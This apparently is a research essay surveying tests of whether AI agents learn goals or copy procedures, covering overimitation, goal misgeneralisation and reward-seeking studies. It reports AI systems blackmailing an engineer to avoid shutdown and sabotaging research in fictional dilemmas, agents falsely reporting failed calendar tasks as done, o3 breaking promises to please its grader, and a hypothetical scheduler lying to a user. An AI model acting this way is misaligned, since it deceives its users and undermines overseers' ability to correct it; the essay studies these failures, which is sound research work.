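These tests measure how a fixed agent uses a demonstration within an episode. To test a procedure learned in training, a developer could train the agent on many tasks where step A is necessary, then give it a tool whose code shows that the step no longer matters. The agent would not need a log, because it would already have learned to do A.

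### An accidental case: "What's 6?"

Given the expression 6 + 2, the language model Gopher output "What's 6?" This situation was rather like the one with the clear box. Asking for values had been useful in all ten examples in the prompt, which had two unknowns each, but 6 + 2 has none. Shah and colleagues didn't design this as a test of overimitation.

The model responded to 9 − 8 by asking "What's 8?", and gave the right answer once the user replied "8". Nothing in the prompt's opening lines called for this useless question. They described a computer system that gives the answer "when the values of all variables are known".

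Gopher did more than repeat the examples, though. Shah and colleagues tested it on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns, and it handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. With one unknown, it generally left out the second question, which would have been useless. The examples had apparently taught it to match its questions to the unknowns, but to ask at least one even when there were no unknowns.

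These results resemble the readable half of the proposed test, with useful questions in some expressions and a useless one in others. They don't include the hidden half, in which asking would have been sensible because the visible text wouldn't show whether the model needed more information. An experimenter could add that half by covering part of the expression.

Asking the question also had no penalty for the model, and Shah and colleagues didn't report separately checking whether it knew the question was useless. Its correct answer afterwards suggests that it could do the arithmetic, but not that it recognised beforehand that it had all the numbers. The ten examples may also have worked as an instruction to ask first, regardless of what was in the opening lines. Gopher's question is therefore a good example of a useless step that survived, but it doesn't show why Gopher kept the step.

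### How well the design transfers

The design works better for software agents than for chimpanzees or children in one respect. Source code can show exactly what a step does, and the experimenter can ask the agent about the actual tool used in the test. Horner and Whiten had to use separate tests with rakes and barriers to find out what their chimpanzees understood.

The advantage disappears if the agent can't understand the mechanism. If it then kept the useless step, that would show only that both versions were opaque to it.

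If an agent passes the checks and still runs the useless command, there are several possible explanations, as there are with children. It may have taken the log as a rule, or its training may have rewarded faithful copying so often that it copies by default. A language model may also have read about similar experiments and recognise what the experimenter is looking for. The extra instructions can separate some of these explanations, but running the useless command isn't enough to show that the agent failed to understand the goal.

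Dropping the step is more informative, provided the agent keeps it when it is useful. The agent must then be using information about the mechanism to reach some result, instead of repeating the whole procedure. But the result needn't be the one its designers wanted. In the room with two switches, an agent trying to get the block into the north corner has as much reason to skip the dead switch as one trying to get it onto the pad.

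## Language models that have read about the tests

The archive test would probably use a language model, which differs from an ape in ways that affect the outcome. The model learned from human writing, and users normally tell it what result they want. Its training data may also include papers about puzzle boxes that describe what the experimenter is looking for.

### Where a copied step could come from

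In pretraining, developers train a language model on a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, often demonstrations of good answers. A user then gives the model a prompt, which may contain examples or a record of earlier work.

If the model runs the useless command A before it files the report, it may be copying the log in its prompt. Or it may have learned the step from fine-tuning demonstrations in which A always came first, or picked up human programmers' habit of running a check before they submit anything.

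| Source of the step | When the model learned it | Comparison that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Log or examples in the prompt | Within the episode | The same model with and without the log |
| Fine-tuning demonstrations | In training | Copies of the model fine-tuned with and without the step |
| Pretraining text | In training | The model before any fine-tuning, without a log |

An ordinary emulation test covers only the first source, because the experimenter controls only what the model sees during the test. A group with no log can show that the model has a habit, but not which stage of training produced it.

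Telling the model its goal also changes what the test measures. A model asked to file a report does not have to infer the goal, so the test shows only whether it prioritizes the requested result over the steps it has seen.

Leaving out the request doesn't guarantee that a test measures goal inference either, as a robot benchmark shows. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave robot-control models a video of a person doing a task, then changed the robot's surroundings. At the easiest level, the robot could repeat the same motion. At the hardest, it had to achieve the same purpose another way, such as by filling a cup from a tap when the person had used a teapot. The nine models performed about equally well at the first three levels, but their performance dropped sharply at the last.

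Some of these models couldn't take the video as input, so Zhou and colleagues gave them a detailed caption that included the purpose of the task. Models that saw the video did better than models that read the caption, so failure to infer the purpose probably doesn't fully explain the collapse. The robots may also have had trouble finding or using the new means. Telling each robot to use the tap would help separate these problems.

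### Tests of older models

*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compared five language models with children aged three to seven and with adults. In one problem, the task is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works because one can trace around it. In what the researchers call the imitation part, they asked instead which object goes best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

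| Group | "Imitation": which objects go together | "Innovation": which object would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Five models, lowest to highest | 59.9–83.3% | 8.87–75.9% |

The experiment includes no demonstration, so the first column measures knowledge of which objects belong together, not imitation as primatologists define it. The models are also long out of date. The design is still useful because it compares an object that only resembles the usual tool with one that would work.

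In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 demonstrations of a sorting task, with every label wrong in a consistent way, such as calling all positive reviews negative. After 40 of these, the accuracy of GPT-J, one of the models, was 28 percentage points lower than after correct demonstrations. GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations called for, so it wasn't just confused.

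The researchers also read the model's predictions partway through its layers, the successive stages of its computation. After examples with wrong labels, GPT-J was right 37% of the time with the whole network and 48% without the layers after the sixteenth. Removing five components that copied labels from earlier examples closed, on average, over a third of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples. The network evidently computed better answers partway through than it gave at the end. But copying the labels wasn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who labels 40 good reviews as bad may want the labels swapped.

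*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether much longer demonstrations would help. The researchers showed models from 2024 up to 512 complete episodes of an expert playing games or moving through a grid, without explaining the task or giving rewards. Extra demonstrations usually made little difference. As a control, the researchers tested the models on an episode identical to the one in the prompt, where copying the actions was enough, and all but one model did well.

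Most of the models could copy a demonstration but often couldn't use it from a new starting position. That looks like learning a procedure, though a model may lose at chess only because it plays badly. On the grid, where the task was easy, some models improved steadily as they saw more demonstrations.

Later work suggests that the choice of demonstrations matters more than the number. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), selecting demonstrations to suit the task, rather than using a fixed one, improved reliability across repeated runs by 20.8 points and robustness to task variations by 23.2 points. Poor examples can also influence models. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models saw 30 rounds of a person setting minimum prices in auctions, and the person's choices could override both the models' usual behaviour and advice based on the optimal theory.

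### Tools that change without notice

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report the closest existing test of an outdated procedure. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, an agent had to list an event's invitees under "attendees" in one version of the calendar and under "guests" in the other. The calendar accepted a request with the wrong word but stored the event with nobody invited.

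Six language models each successfully completed a task on one version, then did a similar task on the same version or the other one. For comparison, they also did the second task with no earlier experience. The models could always search the current documentation, but in some conditions it was incomplete. For instance, it gave the range of priorities as 1 to 4 but didn't specify which was highest.

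| Earlier experience | Success with incomplete documentation | Success with complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| With the current version | 100% | 100% |
| With the other version | 23% | 26–49% |

Incomplete documentation resembles the opaque box, where relying on what worked before is sensible, while complete documentation is more like the clear box. In some runs with complete documentation, the tool's definition contained the new word, but the agents still succeeded only 49% of the time. The results from agents without experience show that the task itself was manageable.

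At most 6% of the experienced agents searched the documentation before making their first change. They referred to the earlier task as often when it was out of date as when it was still valid. When the documentation was complete, agents reported that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

Repeating a call that no longer works fits the definition of a procedure. But the agents may still have wanted the right people at the event and wrongly believed that the old call would invite them. One result supports this explanation. When Xu and colleagues had agents check the stored result after making a change, performance recovered, though this took more than twice as many calls to the model. An agent that cared only about repeating the call would have had no reason to correct it. But announcing the update barely helped.

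Researchers often write an agent's history themselves instead of letting it gain real experience. Xu and colleagues found that including a single checking step in such a history removed most of the harm from outdated experience, because the agents copied the check along with the call. An agent can therefore appear to pursue a result when it has only copied a procedure that includes checking the result. The log in the archive test should leave out such checks or include them in only half the runs.

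### Plans with steps missing

A written plan can take the place of a demonstration. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four language models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. The researchers then removed the whole plan, or removed, added or reordered steps.

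Two of the models, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, still followed much of the standard plan when they were given no plan. When a changed plan put fixing the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. These habits must come from training, though the experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

A model that reproduces a bug against instructions could be using good judgement rather than following a blind habit. Reproducing a bug generally helps, and both models fixed fewer bugs when the plan left that step out.

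In 31 cases across the four models, a model consistently fixed a bug without the standard plan but consistently failed with it. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan led the model to write a faulty test and then keep changing its fix to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug, although it may have seen the correct fix in training.

### Invented rules and other people's quirks

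Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to an overimitation test in *Reading the Room*, using rules that a model was unlikely to have learned in training. One language model joined two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". Otherwise they replied "No response."

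Remembering past discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, so the researchers added a component that studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's answers to fit. They also gave individual group members quirks that nobody enforced. Systems that followed the rule better also tended to copy more of the quirks. In one case the rule was to include a symbol, but the system wrote that the rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were all quirks.

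The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and introduced quirks that used up words, such as opening with a sonnet. When the strongest model did the editing, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 study in which preschool children copied fewer useless actions when copying had a downside.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. One version of the added component was instructed to make the newcomer's answers consistent with the group's messages, so it was partly designed to copy quirks. Versions that considered which answers the group had rejected copied somewhat less. A strict word limit alone could also hurt performance. The children in the clear-box experiments weren't told to copy, and a fair test of language models would likewise ask them only to obtain the benefit that the rule makes available.

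### Training on actions or on reasons

In all of these experiments, the model received the demonstration, plan or experience during the task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) instead studied demonstrations used in fine-tuning. They work with Anthropic, the AI company that develops the language model Claude.

Researchers wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it acts as an agent with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, Claude learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

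The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 generated examples in which it resisted a similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

Next, the researchers gave the model extra instructions that encouraged it to weigh its ethical obligations while writing the answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The examples still showed the model resisting temptation, but now it explained why more often.

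In the third approach, the examples were conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. In one, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. Nothing in these conversations tempts Claude, and it doesn't have to act.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
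| None of these | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar cases | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with better reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The researchers also ran an automated audit that looks for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

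This resembles the agent that always delivered to the north corner. Training on test-like cases produced the right behaviour in those cases but little improvement elsewhere. The advice conversations can't have taught Claude a routine for the test, because it never acts in them, so something more general must have carried over.

It is less clear that what the model learned was a goal, or that the reasons in the examples were responsible. The larger set of test-like cases apparently included better reasoning too, yet it didn't improve the audit results, so the kind of situation in the examples must matter as well as the reasons. The quality of the writing also made a large difference. The advice answers went through a final revision to bring them closer to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead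 of 1%. A model might also learn to talk through the ethics before every decision as a habit, which would be a procedure, though a useful one.

A sharper test, only proposed here, would use cases where the reason for the usual action supports a different one. Suppose in every training example the model does not use someone's private messages, because using them would mean coercing that person. In the test, the person asks the model to use one of their private messages to reschedule their medical appointment. A model that learned only the action should refuse, while one that learned the reason should help.

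Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved mainly because its safety training had covered conversations but hardly any work with tools, so it fell back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text, including science fiction. Consistent with this, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Testing Claude with and without examples in its prompt could have revealed the bad habit, but not that it came from text about AIs.

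### When the test is in the training text

Contamination means that a test, or material that reveals its answers, was in the text a model trained on. Yiu and colleagues had this problem with their "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. They had invented the machine and the word so that nobody could answer from existing knowledge. But they had also published papers about it, and some language models cited those papers as the source of their answers.

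Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail test became public. But training a model on cases similar to the test can cause much the same problem. They point out that the better test results make the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

One check is to repeat an experiment on material the model is less likely to have seen. When Liu and colleagues switched to a set of bugs chosen to overlap less with training text, the models' compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average. The new bugs were also harder, so the reduced overlap explains at most part of the drop.

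A model may also recognise a test it has never read about. The blackmail scenario is rather theatrical, and Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated it as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, Claude's behaviour may show more about how it continues stories than about how it would handle real email. A model that suspects a test could instead behave better than usual.

Contamination should harm some primate designs more than others. In a two-action task, the experimenter picks at random which solution to demonstrate, so a model can't learn from published papers which one it will see. The same is true of the two pads in the ghost and end-state tests. A clear box is more vulnerable, because published descriptions identify the useless step. Even in a two-action task, though, a model that recognises the design may match the demonstration because it has learned that researchers are looking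 for a match.

### New devices and better scoring

The simplest remedy is to build a new device for each study and keep it private until testing is over. A program could generate many versions of the archive tool, with different commands and different useless steps. Changing only the names wouldn't be enough, because a model could still recognise the structure of a puzzle box.

Invented rules help too, but results can depend on their details more than one would expect. In the study by Wynn and colleagues, one system followed a rule to start with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed an equivalent rule for "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. An experimenter who had tried only one of these words would have misjudged the system's ability to learn such rules. Each condition therefore needs many invented rules, assigned at random.

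The score should come from what the model does, because a model that has read about overimitation can explain very well why command A is useless and then run it anyway. Xu and colleagues had a program inspect the stored event, which exposed failures that the agents had reported as successes.

Scoring useless steps also requires a rule for what counts as useless. *LAMB* (2026) calls an action redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task, and isn't needed for a later step. The judgment depends only on what the agent could have known beforehand. By that standard, running the useless command A is redundant only if the agent could read the code.

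Even when an experimenter scores a model's actions, the model may act differently because it recognises the test. To estimate how much this matters, the experimenter could run the archive test in two forms with the same structure. One would look like ordinary office work, and the other would describe a transparent puzzle box with a useless hole in the top. If the model skips the useless step only in the puzzle-box version, it has probably learned about the experiment. Its behaviour in the office version is then the better guide to how it uses demonstrations.

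## What each result would imply for goal misgeneralisation

An agent that does well in training can fail a later test for several reasons, and only some of them involve a wrong goal. The reasons are easiest to compare in the two-pad room proposed for the ghost test. Suppose the red pad was always in the north corner during training and the blue pad always in the south. Only one pad earned a point in each episode, and a visible demonstrator used that one. The agent now nearly always chooses the right pad. At least five explanations fit:

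- It pursues the intended goal, which is to get the block onto the pad that earns the point.
- It pursues a coinciding goal, which is to get the block into the corner where that pad has always been.
- It follows the demonstrator, going wherever the demonstrator goes and doing the same things there.
- It repeats a fixed procedure, with one sequence of movements for each pad.
- It lacks an ability that it didn't need in training but will need in the new setting, whatever its goal.

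The table gives idealised predictions for the three tests proposed earlier and for a moved-goal test, in which the agent watches a full demonstration, the demonstrator leaves, and the pads swap corners before the agent's turn. Nobody appears to have run this set of tests on an AI agent.

| Explanation | Ghost display | End-state display, doorway bricked up | Clear wiring on the dead switch | Moved goal |
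|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Uses the displayed pad | Reaches the displayed pad through the hatch | Skips the switch | Goes to the pad's new corner |
| Coinciding goal | Uses the displayed pad | Reaches the displayed pad through the hatch | Skips the switch | Goes to the old corner |
| Follows the demonstrator | Picks a pad at random | Picks a pad at random | Presses the switch | Goes to the old corner |
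| Fixed procedure | Uses the displayed pad if the display triggers the routine | Gets stuck at the doorway | Presses the switch | Goes to the old corner |
| Lacks the ability | Picks a pad at random | Fails even when told which pad to use | Presses the switch because it can't read the wiring | Fails even when told where to go |

An agent with the intended goal and an agent with the coinciding goal behave identically in the first three tests. Swapping the pads distinguishes them, but it doesn't distinguish an agent with the coinciding goal from one that follows a fixed procedure or one that follows the demonstrator.

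The ghost and end-state predictions also assume that an agent with a goal treats the block's movement or position as evidence of which pad earns the point. But training only gave it a reason to trust demonstrators, so an agent with the goal its designers wanted might still pick a pad at random after a ghost display.

Outcome devaluation, a test psychologists use to study habits, is related to the moved-goal test. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how the experimenter trains an action that earns some outcome and then makes the outcome worthless. The subject stops if the action is goal-directed and continues if it is habitual. This works if the experimenter knows which outcome the subject was working for, but a developer may not know that about an AI agent. If the developer made the red pad worthless, an agent that wanted the block in the north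 corner would keep delivering there, and the developer could mistake its goal for a habit.

### Two results together

Suppose the agent skips the dead switch when it can see the wiring, then goes to the old corner when the pads swap. The probabilities below are invented, and each explanation starts at 20%. The last three columns use the same Bayesian calculation as before.

| Explanation | Chance of skipping the switch | Chance of going to the old corner | Probability after the skip alone | Probability after the old corner alone | Probability after both |
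|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 41% | 2% | 4% |
| Coinciding goal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 41% | 32% | 75% |
| Follows the demonstrator | 0.10 | 0.80 | 5% | 28% | 7% |
| Fixed procedure | 0.10 | 0.80 | 5% | 28% | 7% |
| Lacks the ability | 0.20 | 0.30 | 9% | 11% | 6% |

If the system skips the switch, the odds that it learned the coinciding goal rise by a factor of 2.8. If it goes to the old corner in the moved-goal test, they rise by a factor of 1.8. If it does both, they rise by a factor of 12, which is more than the product of the two factors (about 5), because each result counts against the main alternatives left by the other. Skipping the switch counts against the follower and the fixed procedure, and going to the old corner counts against the intended goal.

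An experimenter who stopped testing after the skip would think the intended goal was twice as likely as before, even though the agent is probably not pursuing it.

The calculation multiplies the chances of the two results under each explanation, which is valid only if one result doesn't affect the chance of the other under that explanation. For example, an agent with poor eyesight might miss both the wiring and the swapped pads, and multiplying the chances would then count the same weakness twice.

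### The wrong goal in CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. In one of them, the CoinRun failure mentioned earlier, an agent was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it. It still got past enemies and obstacles and ran to the end, although only the coin had ever earned it points.

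A program generated the levels with varied layouts, so the agent could not have succeeded by memorising a few sequences of jumps. It could reach the right-hand end by whatever route a level allowed. In the terms of emulation research, it had learned a result and not just a procedure, but the wrong result. Passing an emulation test therefore doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation. The tester also needs situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

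Moving the coin distinguishes "get the coin" from "go right", but an agent that goes right might be heading for the end wall. To check, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it wasn't aiming for the wall.

The result was different for the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

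Langosco and colleagues also put numbers on the difference between having a goal and having the right one. In a small grid, they compared two explanations of an agent's path:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal), over all possible goals

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | policy) × P(policy), over all possible policies

Here an "agent" is trying to reach some square, and a "device" follows a policy that need not be aimed at anything. A lower number in the table's middle columns means the explanation fits the path better.

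| Behaviour after the change | −log P(path given agent) | −log P(path given device) | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorised one route and gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The measure clearly identifies the memorised route, but it gives the right goal and the wrong goal the same probability. Finding out which goal an agent has requires a second calculation that compares how well each goal explains the path.

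### Levels that separate the goals

Training on situations that separate the goals can also prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. But Langosco and colleagues found the problem harder to prevent in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. When they varied the cheese's position within a small area around the top right corner, the mouse kept heading for the corner. It stopped relying on the corner only when that area was quite large.

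Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a general definition of the levels that matter. They compare the true goal with a proxy, a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best score on the true goal by more than a chosen amount, C.

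The definition of a non-distinguishing level is less strict than Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal-environment ambiguity, which requires both goals to have the same optimal policies. In a non-distinguishing level, the true goal may allow behaviour that the proxy doesn't, as long as training there never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally.

Suppose a mouse scores 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so if training can stop within 0.02 of the best possible average, it could produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can exist whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two behaviours (here 0.01) is no larger than the allowed shortfall (here 0.02).

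Their remedy is to train on regret:

regret = best possible score on a level − the policy's score on that level

Minimax regret training is meant to produce the policy with the smallest regret on the levels that are worst for it. The corner-running mouse has an average regret of only 0.01 over the training levels, but its regret is 1 if an adversary, a program that selects levels, picks only those with the cheese outside the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its score after deployment is within the same margin of the best possible score, provided the adversary could have chosen that mix of deployment levels.

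In practice, the adversary has to find the distinguishing levels and estimate the best possible score on each. The researchers tested this in three small grid worlds. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in two of the worlds, or about 1% in the third. The most advanced regret-based method, which could edit levels and had the exact best score for each, worked in all three worlds even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing. When it had to estimate the best score from earlier attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a world with keys and chests.

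A tester could use a similar adversary to search for levels on which a finished agent does badly, though this is only a proposal. High regret alone would not show that the agent learned the wrong goal, because an agent also has high regret on levels it can't solve. The tester would need to check that the agent does well at the proxy on the levels the search finds, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did for ordinary training. The search would also miss any level that the adversary can't generate.

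### Predicting goals from training history

It would help to know in advance which wrong goals an agent is likely to have. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict this from how the agent was trained. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. Some agents learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and others went on to learn a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

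To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, A scores one point above B and B one point above C, so the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs. Excluding near-ties, they then correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for an average of 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Most agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even for pairs of objects they had never had to choose between, though the scores don't show whether a designer would want those preferences.

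Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues also found a preference for colour when they trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A tester who swaps only colours or only shapes could easily miss the feature the agent is pursuing.

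Earlier goals also persisted. After a second stage of training, agents still valued features of the first object that the second one didn't have. Brown and Young's method for predicting this, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a few numbers and simulates training on those:

1. Give each colour and shape a value. The value of an object, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.
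2. Set the chance that the agent pursues the object to e^v ÷ (1 + e^v).
3. For each training stage, repeatedly adjust the values in the direction that makes the agent more likely to pursue that stage's goal. A term that rewards some randomness stops the goal's value from rising beyond a fixed level.
4. Start the next stage with the values left by the previous one.

The full method also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. These settings and two others total 57 numbers, which the researchers fitted once across all 298 agents.

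A simplified example shows why old goals persist. Suppose the model learns all features equally fast without their affecting one another, all values start at 0, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

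When training switches to the black cross, the object is already worth 1 because it is a cross. "Black" and "cross" split the remaining 1, so black ends up with less value than it would have gained by itself. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Brown and Young saw all these effects in their trained agents.

The method predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the researchers ignored how often the agent reached neither. It did almost as well on training histories not used to fit it. On the first measure, a version that used only the last goal scored 77.28%, while one that ignored the order of the goals scored 87.10%. The main lesson is therefore to consider all the goals an agent has trained on, even if their order matters less. The agents all used one network design in one kind of maze, with one training run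 per history, so the fitted numbers may not apply elsewhere.

### When the rival goal is reward itself

For a language model, the coinciding goal may be to satisfy the automated grader that scores its outputs in training. Varying the environment, for example by moving a coin, won't separate this goal from the intended one, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward in every training environment. A regret-based adversary that relied on the same grader's scores would also find no environments where the model has high regret.

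*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals by changing what the model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other these preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

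The study used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The task was the same in both conditions, so the difference shows how much the documents about the grader and leadership affected the model's choice. In both conditions, the later model mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards. The researchers kept the documents' claims out of the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. The method doesn't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

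### From one episode to what training instilled

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's weights before the test, whereas most of the primate-style tests show something to an agent whose weights stay fixed. That agent's response still depends on its training. For example, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), networks trained on many prediction and gambling problems handled new ones almost exactly as an ideal Bayesian learner would. Such a learner starts with expectations that match its training problems, so what it concludes from a few observations depends on what was common in training.

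Concluding that the agent would pursue the same goal without the display requires much stronger evidence. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave language models in a simulated stock-trading task a record of a weaker agent straying from its goal. Models that had otherwise kept to their goal often strayed too, and among those tested only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The models' weights had not changed, so the new goal came from the context, but a tester who saw only these runs might have attributed it to training.

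What a model infers from a demonstration in its prompt also isn't a reliable guide to what it would learn from training on that demonstration. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models could generalise more flexibly from the prompt than from fine-tuning. A model that infers a goal from ten demonstrations in its prompt might therefore learn only a procedure if a developer fine-tuned it on the same ten.

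Two comparisons would support a conclusion about what training instilled. The experimenter could repeat the moved-goal test with other displays and with none. If the agent takes the block to the north corner every time, the display can't be the reason. The experimenter could also give the same display to networks trained with pads that stayed put and to networks trained with pads that moved between episodes. If only the first group goes to the old corner, the difference comes from training. As in the ghost test, each group should contain several networks.

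### Which failure is worse

An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can do more damage than one that follows a rigid procedure. A procedure often fails when something blocks it, whereas an agent with a goal can look for a way around the obstacle, even if the obstacle is a person trying to stop it. Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can cause arbitrarily bad situations, while an incapable one risks only accidents. MEDAL-ADR is a small example, since it scored worse than a random policy by following an anti-expert.

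Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI scheduler that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user called Alice and her friends. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call. A scheduler that followed a rigid procedure would book a table anyway, and Alice could cancel it. The scheduler in their example has the goal of getting her to a restaurant, so it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

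How much developers should worry about each failure also depends on how often it happens. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models tend to fail consistently or unpredictably. They ran each task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance (making different mistakes each time) rather than bias (making the same mistake each time). Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, current models can complete much longer tasks than the 2025 models they tested.

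Their measure also can't show whether wrong goals or rigid procedures are more common, because both produce consistent mistakes. An agent that always delivers a block to the wrong corner has high bias whether it wants it there or is only repeating a route.

Rigid procedures can do serious harm too, especially when nobody checks the results. The agents that kept using outdated calendar calls nearly always reported success. But developers can often fix a rigid procedure by training the agent in more varied conditions, and the same training can make a wrong goal more dangerous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that making an agent's abilities more robust without correcting its goal could worsen the outcome. In the two-pad room, an agent that gets stuck at the bricked-up doorway might learn to use the hatch. If the pads never moved during training, the agent could pass the end-state test and become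 better at delivering the block to the wrong corner.
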